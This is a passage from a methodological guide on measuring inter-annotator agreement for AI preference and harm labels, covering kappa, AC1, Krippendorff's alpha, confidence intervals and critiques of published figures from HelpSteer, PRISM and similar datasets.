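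In *Rating Roulette*, Haldar and Hockenmaier (2025) placed ties in the middle when they analyzed MT-Bench, a benchmark in which people compare conversations with two chatbots. On 761 examples with at least two human labels, alpha between the human judges was 0.478, while their accuracy, defined as matching the majority vote, was 0.827. Haldar and Hockenmaier attribute the gap to chance agreement. If the majority includes the annotator's own vote, that may also contribute, because the vote is partly compared with itself. Three people who flip coins between two options will each match the majority of the three 75% of the time, although any two of them agree only 50% of the time.

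### Rare labels and the dispute over AC1

Some preference projects also have annotators mark whether a response is harmful. Such labels are often lopsided, and here the choice of coefficient matters very much. Suppose two annotators check 100 responses:

| | Second annotator: safe | Second annotator: harmful |
| --- | --- | --- |
| First annotator: safe | 91 | 4 |
| First annotator: harmful | 4 | 1 |

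They agree on 92%. Each marks 5% as harmful, so the chance rate for kappa is 0.95² + 0.05² = 0.905, and

κ = (0.92 − 0.905) / (1 − 0.905) = 0.16

For AC1, the chance rate is 2 × 0.05 × 0.95 = 0.095, and

AC1 = (0.92 − 0.095) / (1 − 0.095) = 0.91

The low kappa reflects real disagreement about which items are harmful. Artstein and Poesio show that when one label is rare and two annotators use it equally often, kappa is close to the share of one annotator's rare labels that the other confirms. Here that share is one in five, so when one annotator sees harm, the other usually does not. Their overall agreement comes mostly from the fact that nearly all the items are safe.

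Gwet proposed AC1, which *Constructing Agreement Coefficients*, a chapter from Gwet's handbook, calls a "paradox-resistant alternative to the unstable Kappa coefficient". The criticism of kappa as unstable is fair. If both annotators had passed the one response they both marked as harmful, kappa would have dropped from 0.16 to −0.04, while AC1 would have stayed at 0.91. Menzner and Leidner cite simulations by Konstantinidis and colleagues in which AC1 often varied less from sample to sample than several versions of kappa.

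Kappa also depends on the share of harmful responses in the batch. Two annotators who each mislabel a random 10% of responses agree 82% of the time, whatever that share is. Their kappa is 0.64 if half the responses are truly harmful, but 0.25 if only 5% are. An auditor who compares kappas from two batches with different shares of harmful content could easily conclude, wrongly, that the annotators had become worse.

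The main objection to AC1, which Menzner and Leidner cite from Vach and Gerke, is that replacing kappa with AC1 changes the underlying model instead of improving an estimate of the same quantity. The difference is clearest when annotators are guessing. Suppose two annotators each mark a random 5% of responses as harmful. On average, they agree on 90.5% of responses, which gives a kappa of 0 and an AC1 of 0.90. The annotators in the table share one finding, yet their AC1 is only slightly higher, at 0.91.

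A long checklist can inflate AC1 as well. In a small worked example, Menzner and Leidner had three annotators mark four sentences for 31 types of bias, 20 of which nobody used. AC1 was 0.90 across all 31 types but 0.65 with the unused types removed. The pooled coefficient, which corresponds to Fleiss' kappa, was 0.23 in both cases.

Gwet's model, which underlies AC1, takes lopsided labels as evidence that annotators knew what they were doing, since guessing would have spread the labels more evenly. That is reasonable for careful annotators who look hard for harm and seldom find it. But annotators who click "safe" by default to get through the work produce equally lopsided labels. AC1 does not distinguish these two groups, which is often what the auditor is trying to do.

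A real example has almost the same numbers as the table. In *Move Fast and Mend Things* (Rowe, Srivastava and colleagues, 2026), a study of Reddit posts about harm from AI, two researchers checked 100 summaries written by a language model for factual accuracy. They agreed on 92%, with a kappa of 0.29 and an AC1 of 0.91. Rowe and colleagues attribute the low kappa to the rarity of bad summaries and describe agreement as consistently strong. Yet their figures imply that the researchers agreed on rejecting only two summaries and disagreed about eight others, so they agreed strongly that most summaries were good but only weakly about which ones were bad.

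Their argument is stronger for several smaller samples in which kappa was exactly zero. Kappa is zero whenever one annotator gives every item the same label, however often the two annotators agree. Such a zero indicates that the sample contained too little variety to measure anything.

For rare labels, an audit should publish the four counts in the table, from which a reader can calculate any of these coefficients. It should also report agreement separately for each label, calculated as twice the number of items to which both annotators gave the label, divided by the total number of times the two annotators gave it. In the example this is 2/10, or 20%, for "harmful" and 182/190, or 96%, for "safe". Together, these two figures describe the agreement better than any single coefficient. Kappa or alpha should be the main coefficient if the rare label is the one that matters, as it generally is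 with harm. Reporting AC1 as well shows how much the result depends on the model of chance. Menzner and Leidner recommend naming the main coefficient in advance, which prevents an auditor from choosing whichever looks best. Verbal ratings such as "moderate" and "substantial" come from scales devised for kappa and do not apply to AC1.

### Krippendorff's alpha by hand

Krippendorff's alpha is the usual choice when comparisons have different numbers of labels, as they do in most preference datasets. The calculation is short enough to do by hand. In this example, three annotators share eight comparisons, and a dash marks a missing label.

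| Comparison | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Annotator P | A | B | A | – | B | A | B | B |
| Annotator Q | A | B | B | A | B | – | – | B |
| Annotator R | A | – | A | A | B | B | – | – |

The auditor excludes comparison 7 because it has only one label, with no other label to compare it with. The other seven comparisons have 17 labels in total, 8 As and 9 Bs.

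Next, the auditor looks for comparisons that contain both labels. For each one, the number of A–B pairs is divided by the number of labels minus one. Comparison 3 has two As and one B, which makes two A–B pairs, and 2 / (3 − 1) = 1. Comparison 6 has one A and one B, which makes one pair, and 1 / (2 − 1) = 1. The total is 2. For two unordered labels, Krippendorff's formula is

α = 1 − (n − 1) × (total) / (n_A × n_B) = 1 − 16 × 2 / (8 × 9) = 0.56

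Dividing by the number of labels minus one weights each comparison in proportion to its number of labels. Comparison 1 has three labels and comparison 2 has two, so comparison 1 counts 1.5 times as much. If the auditor had pooled all the pairs without this division, comparison 1 would have counted three times as much.

This reduces but does not remove the bias that arises when a project orders extra labels only for contentious comparisons, as HelpSteer2 did. A comparison with five labels still counts 5/3 as much as one with three. Alpha can be calculated with missing labels, but it doesn't correct for why they are missing. If annotators skip the comparisons they find hardest, alpha will be too high.

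For a dataset of realistic size, auditors can use the R package irrCAC, which is documented on CRAN. It calculates Cohen's kappa, Scott's pi, AC1, alpha and the agreement rate from the same table, so seeing how far they differ takes little effort.

### Confidence intervals

Correcting for chance magnifies sampling error because the formula divides by 1 − pₑ. Suppose 400 comparisons are doubly labeled and the agreement rate, p, is 73%. Kappa is 2p − 1 here, so its 95% confidence interval runs from 0.37 to 0.55, twice as wide as the interval for p. Rare labels magnify the error much more. If the harm table above came from 1,000 responses instead of 100, with the same proportions, the interval would be roughly 0.05 to 0.27 for kappa and 0.89 to 0.93 for AC1.

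These intervals do not account for clustering by annotator, and the methods built into standard software have other problems. Gwet, in *Large-Sample Variance of Fleiss Generalized Kappa*, shows that the usual variance formula for Fleiss' kappa, which packages such as SPSS have used, is invalid for confidence intervals. The procedure that Hayes and Krippendorff published for alpha resamples individual pairs of labels, which treats them as independent. In their newspaper example, it drew from 239 pairs and gave an interval of 0.71 to 0.81. That interval is probably too narrow, because the pairs came from only 40 articles and five people.

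Resampling both whole comparisons and whole annotators is sounder. To combine the two draws correctly, the auditor weights each pair of labels by the product of three counts: the number of times the comparison was drawn and the number of times each of the two annotators was drawn. The auditor never pairs an annotator with their own copy, since copies always agree. For each resample, the auditor recalculates the statistic, including its chance term, and the middle 95% of the results is the confidence interval.

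Drawing both at once tends to make the interval somewhat too wide, which is the safer error in an audit. With only four or five annotators, a random draw will often leave out half the team, and the results will be erratic. The auditor can instead leave out one annotator at a time and report how much the coefficient changes.

The jackknife, a more formal version of leaving data out, also estimates the variance of a coefficient. Hughes (2022) developed a jackknife for alpha in *Toward improved inference for Krippendorff's Alpha agreement coefficient* and found that it gave much better intervals than the customary bootstrap.

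To test whether agreement has changed between two batches, the auditor should resample the difference between their coefficients. If the same annotators worked on both batches, each draw should use the same people for both. Checking whether the coefficients' separate confidence intervals overlap is cruder and can miss real changes.

### The reliability of a vote

The statistics so far measure how well one annotator's label predicts another's. If the developer trains on a vote or an average, that combined label is more reliable than a single annotator's. *k-Rater Reliability* (Wong and Paritosh, 2022) criticizes researchers for routinely combining labels but reporting only the reliability of single ones.

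They tested the difference on WordSim-353, a set of 353 word pairs that 13 people had rated for similarity from 1 to 10. Wong and Paritosh collected two fresh sets of 13 ratings for every pair. When they compared one rating from each set, alpha was 0.574. When they compared the averages of all 13, it was 0.940. The Spearman–Brown formula predicts this kind of improvement from the reliability r of a single rating:

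reliability of an average of k ratings = k × r / [1 + (k − 1) × r]

With r estimated from only two ratings per word pair, the formula's predictions closely matched the measured results up to k = 13.

The formula applies to averages of numbers, but preference datasets mostly use majority votes between two options, and Wong and Paritosh knew of no coefficient for those. A general formula is hard to find because datasets with the same agreement and kappa can divide annotators differently. For example, two datasets could each have 73% agreement and a kappa of 0.46. In the first, every comparison divides annotators about 84 to 16. In the second, annotators are unanimous on 46% of comparisons and evenly split on the rest.

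If two separate panels of three annotators vote on the first dataset, the panels agree 87% of the time, for a kappa of 0.74. In the second dataset they still agree only 73% of the time, and kappa stays at 0.46. Larger panels would not help there, because the vote on an evenly split comparison is equally likely to go either way at any odd panel size. The Spearman–Brown formula gives 0.72 for both datasets, which is correct if each comparison is scored by the share of the three annotators who chose A. Reducing that share to a winner discards the information about which comparisons were close.

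An auditor therefore cannot determine how reliable a vote is from the agreement rate alone. To measure reliability directly, the auditor can have two independent panels of k annotators vote on the same comparisons, then calculate kappa between the two sets of results. With five annotators per panel, each comparison needs ten labels, which the most heavily labeled part of Community Alignment already has. For a new project, a few hundred comparisons labeled this way would be enough for a rough estimate.

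Wong and Paritosh recommend reporting both figures. The single-label figure describes the annotation process, including how clear the instructions are, while the combined figure describes the labels the model is trained on. If a project buys only one label for most comparisons, as Stiennon and colleagues did, only the single-label figure applies to its training data.

### Matching the statistic to the data

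| Data | Statistic | Report with it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Forced choice between A and B, random order | Agreement rate p, and 2p − 1 | Share of As, to check for a position habit |
| The same, with varying numbers of labels | Krippendorff's alpha, unordered | How many labels each comparison has, and why |
| A, B or tie | Alpha or weighted kappa, with ties halfway | Share of ties, and the result with ties dropped |
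| Strength of preference, two annotators | Weighted kappa | Linear or quadratic weights |
| Strength of preference, more annotators or missing labels | Alpha with ordinal distance | The unordered alpha; AC2 if most labels fall at one point |
| Rare label, such as "harmful" | Fleiss' kappa or alpha | All counts, agreement on each label, and AC1 |
| Checklist of several harms | Fleiss' kappa or alpha for each harm | How often annotators used each category |
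| Average of numerical ratings | Spearman–Brown reliability for k annotators | Reliability of a single rating |
| Majority vote | Kappa between the votes of two separate panels | Kappa between single annotators |
| One merged "chosen" and "rejected" pair | None | The fact that agreement cannot be calculated |

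## Interpreting published agreement figures

Published kappas for helpfulness and preference labels in NVIDIA's HelpSteer2 and HelpSteer3 data range from 0.39 to 0.89, although most describe the same response pairs. The figures differ mainly in what the annotators judged and which labels the researchers removed before calculating kappa.

| Weighted kappa | What annotators judged | Labels included |
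| --- | --- | --- |
| 0.465 | HelpSteer2: helpfulness of one response | First labels collected |
| 0.706 | Same | After quality control |
| 0.791 | Same | Also without samples that still had wide disagreement |
| 0.389 | HelpSteer2: preference inferred from two helpfulness ratings | All annotations |
| 0.489 | HelpSteer2: preference stated directly | Before filtering |
| 0.843 | Same | Three most similar labels, if they span at most two points |
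| 0.878 | Same | Also without pairs whose labels average out to zero |
| 0.890 | HelpSteer3: preference stated directly | Three most similar labels, if they span at most two points |

### The HelpSteer series

For *HelpSteer2* (Wang, Dong and colleagues, 2024), about 1,000 Scale AI annotators rated responses on a five-point scale. To raise kappa from 0.465 to 0.706, NVIDIA clarified its guidelines, and Scale removed annotators whom it distrusted or who often disagreed with others. When the first three annotators differed by more than two points on helpfulness, two more rated the sample, and NVIDIA kept only the three labels closest to each other. It then dropped the roughly 10% of samples on which annotators still differed by more than two points, which raised kappa to 0.791. In total, NVIDIA and Scale discarded about half of all annotations.

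Clearer guidelines probably made the annotators more consistent, but several other steps removed labels because those labels differed from others, which also raises agreement. The three published figures do not separate the two effects.

The 0.389 measures a different quantity. In *Diverging Preferences*, Zhang and colleagues subtracted each annotator's score for one response from their score for the other to infer a preference. They also included the annotations that NVIDIA had left out. Subtraction cancels an annotator's general leniency, which should raise agreement. Leniency can vary a lot. In *Preferences Order, Ratings Anchor* (2026), a study of aesthetic judgments, annotators' average scores ranged from 2.30 to 3.65. However, subtraction also cancels whatever the two responses have in common, such as a hard prompt that neither handles well, and annotators may agree about that. The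 kappa for inferred preferences can therefore be lower than the kappa for ratings even if the annotators were equally careful.

In *HelpSteer2-Preference*, annotators also stated their preferences directly, on a scale from −3 (the first response is much better) to 3 (the second is much better), with no zero. The paper reports a kappa of 0.489 for these labels before filtering. When two responses had the same helpfulness score, annotators still consistently preferred one in 45.5% of cases. Subtracting the scores would have missed these preferences.

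NVIDIA then kept the three most similar labels for each pair and dropped the pair if those three spanned more than two points. For example, if four annotators chose −3, −1, 2 and 3, the three most similar labels are −1, 2 and 3, which span four points, so the pair is dropped. This step removed 10% of pairs and raised kappa to 0.843. Removing the 22% of remaining pairs whose labels averaged about zero raised kappa further, to 0.878.

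*HelpSteer3-Preference* (Wang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) reports a kappa of 0.890 for its own data and lists 0.878 for the older HelpSteer2-Preference. This comparison slightly understates the new dataset's advantage, because the 0.890 includes pairs whose ratings average zero and the 0.878 excludes them. With those pairs included, the older dataset's figure is 0.843. The paper attributes its high kappa to strict recruitment, quality control and filtering, but readers would need a figure from before filtering to tell how much of the agreement is due to the annotators.

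Kappa also depends on how widely the labels are spread. In HelpSteer3, it was 0.857 for multilingual pairs and 0.896 for general ones, although annotators in the two groups disagreed by about the same amount. With quadratic weights, kappa is roughly 1 − D/(2V), where D is the average squared gap between two annotators' labels and V is the variance of all labels. Solving for D with the published spreads gives 0.8 to 0.9 for both groups. The multilingual kappa was lower because those annotators, who worked for a different vendor, used the ends of the scale less often.

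### Keeping the labels that agree

Keeping the three most similar labels produces agreement even among annotators who guess. If four annotators each flip a coin to choose between A and B, there are 16 equally likely outcomes.

| Split among four annotators | Outcomes | The three labels kept |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 4 to 0 | 2 | Unanimous |
| 3 to 1 | 8 | Unanimous |
| 2 to 2 | 6 | Two against one |

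The kept labels are unanimous in ten outcomes. In the other six, one pair of labels in three agrees. The agreement rate is therefore

10/16 + (6/16 × 1/3) = 0.75

and kappa is 2 × 0.75 − 1 = 0.5. If five annotators flip coins, at least three of them always match, so the kept labels are always unanimous and kappa is 1.0. With three annotators there is nothing to select, and kappa is 0, as it should be for guesses.

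Removing pairs on which annotators disagree widely can produce a high kappa even if the labels are random. Suppose three annotators choose at random from NVIDIA's six preference labels, and the filter keeps pairs whose labels span two points or less. Only 60 of the 216 possible combinations meet this limit, so the filter would remove 72% of pairs. Among the remaining pairs, the average squared difference between two labels is 1.47, compared with 8.6 if those labels were shuffled, which gives a kappa of 0.83. Removing pairs whose average label rounds to zero raises it to 0.86. This calculation does not show that HelpSteer's labels are random, and other figures indicate that they are not.

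NVIDIA's figures after the same steps were 0.843 and 0.878, barely higher than those for random guesses. The kappa of 0.489 before filtering is better evidence that its annotators were not guessing, because guesses would have given zero. The share of pairs removed is also useful evidence, but only when considered with the number of annotators. With five random labels per pair, at least three always fall on the same side of zero, so the filter would remove nothing.

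An auditor can test how reliable the final labels are by repeating the whole procedure, including the filtering, with a second panel and comparing the results. If the filter keeps only unanimous items, two panels of five coin flippers would each report a kappa of 1.0, but their labels would match on only about half of the items both panels kept.

Selecting annotators instead of labels has a similar effect. In *ARGUS* (2026), seven students judged which argumentative texts contained stories, with a Fleiss' kappa of 0.40. When the researchers grouped the students by how well they agreed with each other, kappa rose to 0.50 in one group and 0.61 in the other. The researchers interpreted this as evidence of two perspectives on what a story is. They may be right, but sorting people by agreement tends to raise agreement within the groups even when their differences are due to chance. It would be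 fairer to form the groups using half of the texts and calculate kappa on the other half.

Pooling several questions can also produce a higher figure from the same labels. *Designing a Robust LLM-Based Evaluation System for Agentic AI in Drug Discovery* (2026) reports a Fleiss' kappa of 0.54 for all its rating dimensions pooled, and notes that this is higher than the average of the separate kappas. Suppose two annotators each answer at random, marking 90% of responses as polite and 10% as original. Kappa is 0 on each question. But they agree 82% of the time, and half of all their answers are "yes", so the pooled kappa is (0.82 − 0.5) / (1 − 0.5) = 0.64. It is above 0 only because both annotators answer "yes" more often for politeness than for originality.

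### From agreement to accuracy

If each comparison has one right answer, an auditor can estimate how often annotators are right from how often they agree. The simplest model assumes that every annotator is right with the same probability q on every comparison, and that their errors are independent. Two annotators agree when both are right or both are wrong:

p = q² + (1 − q)²

Solving for q gives

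q = [1 + √(2p − 1)] / 2

At 72% agreement, the rate in OpenAI's 2020 summarization data, q is 0.83. About one label in six would be wrong.

If annotators and researchers are each right 83% of the time, a majority vote of three annotators is right 92% of the time and should agree with a researcher 78% of the time. Stiennon and colleagues measured 77% in the same data. The earlier prediction of 81% assumed that researchers were always right, and allowing for their errors removes most of the gap between prediction and measurement.

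This is a good fit, but quite different assumptions fit nearly as well:

| Explanation of 72% agreement | Share of labels that are right | Predicted agreement between a vote of three and a researcher |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Everyone errs independently and equally often | 83% | 78% |
| 10% of comparisons mislead everyone, and errors on the rest are independent | 73% | 77% |
| 44% of comparisons are obvious, and everyone guesses on the rest | 72% | 72% |

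The measured 77% counts against the last explanation, but the others are too close to tell apart. Shared errors, such as the annotators' belief that the sky takes its color from the sea, could thus lower accuracy by ten points without the check detecting it. Annotators may also differ in skill. If one is right 95% of the time and another 74%, they will also agree on about 72% of comparisons.

The equation has a second solution, q = 0.17, because annotators who are right 17% of the time agree with each other as often as annotators who are right 83% of the time. Ruling it out requires evidence other than the agreement rate. If the comparison is a matter of taste, 83% is the share of people who prefer the more popular response, not an accuracy.

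A weaker assumption gives an upper limit on annotators' average accuracy instead of an estimate. Xu, Walder and Xu (2021), in *Humanly Certifying Superhuman Classifiers*, assume only that one annotator being right never makes another less likely to be right. Two annotators are then both right at least as often as if they were independent. Since they agree whenever both are right, the average accuracy of a large pool cannot exceed the square root of the agreement rate. At 72% agreement, the limit is 85%.

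### Figures from different tasks

Agreement often looks higher on factual subjects than on matters of taste, but which responses are compared can matter just as much. Lv, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Query-Specific Rubrics from Human Preferences for DeepResearch Report Generation*, recruited 16 experts to compare long research reports written by AI systems. On 5,651 pairs, each judged by three experts, the agreement rate was 71.4% and Fleiss' kappa was 0.428. Kappa was highest for law and regulation (0.503) and science and technology (0.476), and lowest for daily life (0.371) and the arts (0.348). The agreement rate was about 75% for law and 67% for the arts. The researchers say agreement is higher in law and science because claims in those fields are easier to verify.

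Yet in *Rubric Curriculum RL* (2026), annotators who compared short stories agreed with each other between 76.8% and 84.8% of the time, more than Lv's experts did on law. This is probably because the stories came from a small model before and after extra training, so one was often clearly better. Lv and colleagues, by contrast, discarded weak reports and kept the two best for each question, because close pairs teach a model more about fine distinctions.

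Close pairs also make it harder to tell what a low agreement figure means. *How Humans Help LLMs* (2025) shows mathematically that when most pairs are close, careful and careless annotators produce statistically similar labels. If careful annotators choose the better response 55% of the time, two of them agree on 50.5% of comparisons, while two people choosing at random agree on 50%.

The published interval for Lv's kappa, 0.412 to 0.444, is about as wide as resampling comparisons alone would produce, so it probably leaves out the uncertainty from having only 16 experts.

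Some studies report how often annotators are unanimous, which is not directly comparable with a pairwise agreement rate. In *SocialArena* (2026), three annotators chose among four labels and were unanimous on 39.2% of samples, compared with 6.25% expected from uniform guessing. Exactly two agreed on another 52.5%. One of the three pairs agrees in those cases, so the pairwise agreement rate is 39.2% + 52.5% / 3, or about 57%. Correcting for uniform guessing gives a coefficient of 0.42, close to Lv's. But the coefficient would be only 0.27 if two of the labels made up 90% of the annotators' choices, in equal shares.

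The highest figures come from *LLMAdBench* (Ai, Liu and colleagues, 2026), a study of where people prefer to see an advertisement in a chatbot's answer. *LLMAdBench* reports reliabilities for overall preference of 0.975 when the advertisement carried a "sponsored" label and 0.966 when it did not. These numbers do not measure agreement between annotators on individual comparisons, which cannot be calculated from one label per question. The benchmark has six questions about each of 1,548 comparisons in each of the two conditions, or 18,576 in total, and exactly that many human judgments, so each question about each comparison has only one label.

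Ai and colleagues got their figures by repeatedly splitting the conversations into random halves, estimating the average popularity of four advertisement positions in each half, and correlating the results. Averages can be stable even when individuals disagree. Suppose 60% of people prefer an advertisement at the end of an answer to one at the start. Two people then agree only 52% of the time, but if each half has 129 such comparisons, most people will prefer the end in both halves about 98% of the time.

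The two levels can be far apart even in this benchmark. A model trained on its labels matched individual judgments only 51% of the time with the "sponsored" label and 56% without it, with ties as a third option. The high reliability was also measured within a single group of 12 annotators, who supplied the labels for both halves, so the figures don't indicate whether another 12 people would prefer the same positions.

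### Verbal labels for kappa

Many papers describe kappa values in words, using a scale that Landis and Koch published in 1977. On this scale, agreement is slight up to 0.20, fair up to 0.40, moderate up to 0.60, substantial up to 0.80, and almost perfect above that. Landis and Koch themselves called these boundaries arbitrary.

On this scale, the kappa of 0.40 in *ARGUS* is "fair" and Lv's 0.428 is "moderate", although they differ by only 1.4 percentage points of agreement for a forced choice between two responses in random order. Authors also use the terms inconsistently. *STORYTELLER* (2025) describes kappas above 0.8 as "almost perfect agreement", while NVIDIA calls that range "strong". Even random labels would reach that range after passing through NVIDIA's filters.

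A threshold is more useful if it is based on how the developer will use the labels. If a developer can accept one label in five that goes against what most annotators would choose, the simple model of independent, equal errors requires 68% agreement, or a kappa of 0.36, which is only "fair". If the developer can accept only one in twenty, the model requires 90.5% agreement, or a kappa of 0.81. The right threshold also depends on whether the developer trains on single labels or on votes.

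### Human agreement as a ceiling

Lv and colleagues call their experts' 71.4% agreement a "practical upper bound" for any model trained on their labels. Their model reached 65.68%. They conclude that it closed most of the gap and that the remaining errors come largely from ambiguous pairs.

The 71.4% figure is how often one expert matches another, while the model's score is how often it matches the majority vote of three experts. The best possible model would always choose the report that most experts prefer. If every pair divided experts about 83 to 17, this model would match the vote 92% of the time. If experts were unanimous on 43% of pairs and evenly split on the rest, it would match the vote only 71.4% of the time. These are the extremes, so the highest achievable score is between 71.4% and 92%. Three labels per pair cannot narrow that range, because both extremes produce unanimous votes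 equally often. The remaining errors may come from ambiguous pairs, as Lv and colleagues believe, but much of the gap could also come from flaws in the model.

A model can also agree with individual annotators more than they agree with each other. *Inter-annotator agreement is not the ceiling of machine learning performance* (Richie, Grover and Tsui, 2022) demonstrates this with simulations. Two simulated annotators labeled items with probabilities that depended on a single variable, and a simple model learned from 1,000 of their labels. The annotators' kappa with each other was 0.16, but the model's average kappa with them was about 0.35. The model's agreement was higher because it averaged out the noise in the labels and always gave the more likely label, while each annotator sometimes gave the less likely one by chance.

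The model kept its advantage under a broad range of conditions, but could lose it when annotators relied on information the model did not have. Richie and colleagues also cite 20 real systems that outperformed agreement between annotators. Low agreement was still a warning sign in their simulations, since the model tended to do worse when annotators agreed less.

Language models, too, sometimes agree with people more than people agree with each other. *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation* (2026) repeated the text-labeling tasks of 14 published studies. On the seven tasks where people agreed least, their average agreement with each other was 0.28, while all but one of the language models had agreement with people of 0.29 to 0.44. On the seven more reliable tasks, average agreement between people was 0.61, and the same models' agreement with people ranged from 0.47 to 0.64.

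Xu and colleagues use their upper limit on annotators' accuracy to test whether a model is more accurate than the average annotator. With 72% agreement among many annotators, a model that matched their combined labels more than 85% of the time would pass. The test assumes that when the combined label is wrong, the model is more likely to give the right answer than to repeat the mistake. A model trained on the sky comparison could violate this assumption, because it may have learned the annotators' mistake.

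## Testing individual annotators

When two annotators disagree, their agreement rate does not show whether either was careless, or which one. To find out, an auditor has to test each annotator separately. Five tests can help, although an annotator could fail any of them for more than one reason.

| Test | What a failure suggests | What a failure cannot show |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Hidden repeats | The annotator guessed or has only a weak preference | Which of the two it was |
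| Swapped display order | The annotator tends to pick one position | Whether the cause is laziness or two equally good responses |
| Reworded equivalents | The annotator's judgment depends on phrasing | Whether the two versions really mean the same |
| Known-answer questions | The annotator was inattentive or lacked knowledge | How well the annotator judges close comparisons |
| Response times | The annotator did not read both responses | Whether a few lines were enough to decide |

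### Hidden repeats

To measure self-agreement, the auditor repeats some of an annotator's earlier comparisons later in that person's work. The gap has to be long enough that the annotator doesn't remember the first answer. *Position*, an ICML paper by Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), recommends at least 20 other items between the original and the repeat and, if possible, a different session. It suggests repeating 5 to 8% of each annotator's items, with at least 15 to 20 repeats per person.

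Twenty repeats are enough to identify someone who guesses, but not to rank annotators. Suppose the auditor requires the same answer on at least 15 of 20 repeats. Someone who flips coins will pass only 2% of the time, but someone whose true self-agreement is 80% will fail 20% of the time. Reliably distinguishing 80% self-agreement from 70% takes about 140 repeats.

Few preference datasets have annotators judge the same comparison twice. *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026) is one exception. Participants compared pairs of chatbot responses to their own past queries, and only one response in each pair drew on personal information about them. Three days later, ten participants judged 75 of their comparisons again without seeing their earlier answers. They preferred the same response in 51 (68%). Self-agreement was 74% (34 of 46) where the original preference was strong and 59% (17 of 29) where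 it was slight.

The researchers then trained and tested their model on strong preferences only, because the slight ones were less consistent. Slight preferences may well be less consistent, but the 15-point difference has a margin of error of about 22 points. The overall figure is also imprecise, with a 95% interval of 57% to 79% even before accounting for there being only ten participants.

A self-agreement of 68% sounds worse than it is. It is what results if a person picks the same response with probability 0.8 each time:

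0.8² + 0.2² = 0.68

About one answer in three changes when a question is repeated, but only one label in five goes against the person's usual choice. The study's participants could also answer "about the same", and switching to that answer counted as a change. These ties made up 18% of all judgments in the study. If they were equally common among the repeated questions, more than half of the 24 changed answers were switches to a tie rather than reversals.

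*How Humans Help LLMs* gives a formula that relates self-agreement to effort:

self-agreement = 1/2 + η(1 − δ)/2

Here η is the share of comparisons that the annotator considers carefully, and the annotator guesses on the rest. δ is the share of those carefully considered comparisons on which the annotator is so undecided that the second answer is effectively random. If the first and second answers agree 68% of the time, η(1 − δ) is 0.36. Participants could produce this figure by guessing on 64% of comparisons and never being undecided on the rest. They could also produce it by considering every comparison carefully but being undecided on 64%, so repeats alone cannot distinguish guessing from indecision.

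Repeats do help to explain disagreement between people. Suppose each annotator has some probability of choosing A on each comparison, and doesn't remember earlier answers. Then for any two annotators

disagreement with each other = average disagreement with themselves + average squared gap between their probabilities

Suppose annotators agree with their own earlier labels 80% of the time and with each other 70% of the time. Then 20 of the 30 points of disagreement between annotators would remain even if everyone had identical tastes, and only the other 10 reflect lasting differences between people.

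The effort formula paper argues that repeats are also more efficient than checking an annotator against an expert, who may have different tastes. It estimates that an expert would have to check 100 to 500 labels per annotator on three of the four preference datasets it examined. The comparison assumes that careful annotators seldom change their minds, however close the two responses are. The memory study gives some reason to doubt that assumption.

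### Swapped order and reworded equivalents

An annotator who always picks the first response will have perfect self-agreement if every repeat keeps the original order. The auditor should therefore swap the order on a random half of the repeats. If self-agreement is 84% in the original order and 72% in the swapped order, the annotator probably chose by position about 12% of the time.

Another check, which needs no repeated comparisons, is to count how often the annotator picks the first response across all their work. When the order is shuffled, an annotator who picks the first response regardless of merit 20% of the time, and judges on merit otherwise, will choose it 60% of the time instead of about half. Over 400 comparisons, an annotator without this bias would rarely have a share outside 45% to 55% by chance.

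To test an annotator with reworded equivalents, the auditor changes the phrasing of the question or the prompt but not its meaning. Ghafouri and colleagues give the example of asking whether a response is helpful and then whether it assists the user effectively. Asking whether it is accurate, and then whether it is accurate and complete, would be a bad test because the second version adds a criterion. The auditor can have one annotator judge both versions some time apart, or give each version to different annotators and compare the results. The second design costs less but mixes the effect of wording with differences between annotators.

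Consistency tests cannot detect some problems. An annotator who takes "helpful" to mean "informative", when the developer meant "emotionally supportive", may give the same answers every time. To discover this misunderstanding, the auditor has to ask annotators how they interpreted the instructions.

### Two public datasets

Ghafouri and colleagues used repeats and rewordings to argue that many labels do not express real preferences. They draw on decades of survey research, including a 1964 study by Philip Converse in which people's answers to the same political questions at different times were only weakly related. Some respondents seemed to have no opinion and answered anyway. Others may form an opinion on the spot, based on whatever the question brings to mind.

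Ghafouri and colleagues looked for similar behavior in two datasets. In PRISM, Kirk and colleagues had participants rate each response with a slider, and recorded its position as a score from 1 to 100 without showing participants the number. In *PluriHarms*, Li, Mire and colleagues (2026) had 100 people rate the same 150 prompts for harmfulness from 0 to 100. Neither dataset deliberately repeats items, so Ghafouri and colleagues used a language model's numerical representations of the text to find pairs of similar items that the same person had rated. They called a pair inconsistent if its scores differed by at least 15 points, roughly one standard deviation of the differences within annotators.

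| | PRISM | PluriHarms |
| --- | --- | --- |
| What people rated | Responses to their own prompts | Harmfulness of prompts |
| Similar pairs | 683 | 673 |
| Inconsistent pairs | 136 (19.9%) | 240 (35.7%) |
| Median annotator's share of inconsistent pairs | 56.4% | 36.7% |

Both columns need correction. For PRISM, an appendix gives an inconsistency rate of 54.9% at the same similarity threshold, but from 43,933 pairs instead of 683. PRISM participants saw up to four models' responses to each prompt, so the larger set probably includes different responses to one prompt, which participants may score differently because they prefer one to another. The median of 56.4% probably also comes from this larger set, so it is poor evidence that the typical annotator is inconsistent.

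The 673 PluriHarms observations come from only seven pairs of prompts, and the researchers judged that four of those pairs differ in harmfulness. On the three pairs they considered equivalent, 29% of ratings differed by more than 15 points and 17% by more than 30.

The most striking example is a pair of prompts about a nuclear reactor. One asks how to override the boron controls and rapidly increase reactivity while ignoring alarms. The other asks for a plan to maximize power by changing boron levels while suppressing automatic shutdown. One annotator rated the first prompt 100 and the second 0. But the two prompts may not be equivalent. The first scored 15 points higher on average, so annotators in general seem to have read it as more dangerous, perhaps because "maximize power" can sound like an engineering goal.

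A pair about finding security flaws in software is better evidence of inconsistency. Its two versions had almost the same average score (48 and 49), but 22% of annotators rated them more than 30 points apart.

For PRISM, the researchers narrowed the 136 inconsistent pairs to 44 in which the prompt, response and model were all identical, then sorted these by hand.

| Classification | Cases | Example |
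| --- | --- | --- |
| No real preference | 25 | The same reply to "Hello" scored 10, 50 and 100 |
| Preference formed on the spot | 14 | A neutral answer on whether Kanye West is a good role model scored 87 and 54 |
| Confusion about the task | 4 | A response that only repeated the prompt scored 47 and 1 |
| Real but unsettled preference | 1 | Agreement with a political statement scored 63 and 85 |

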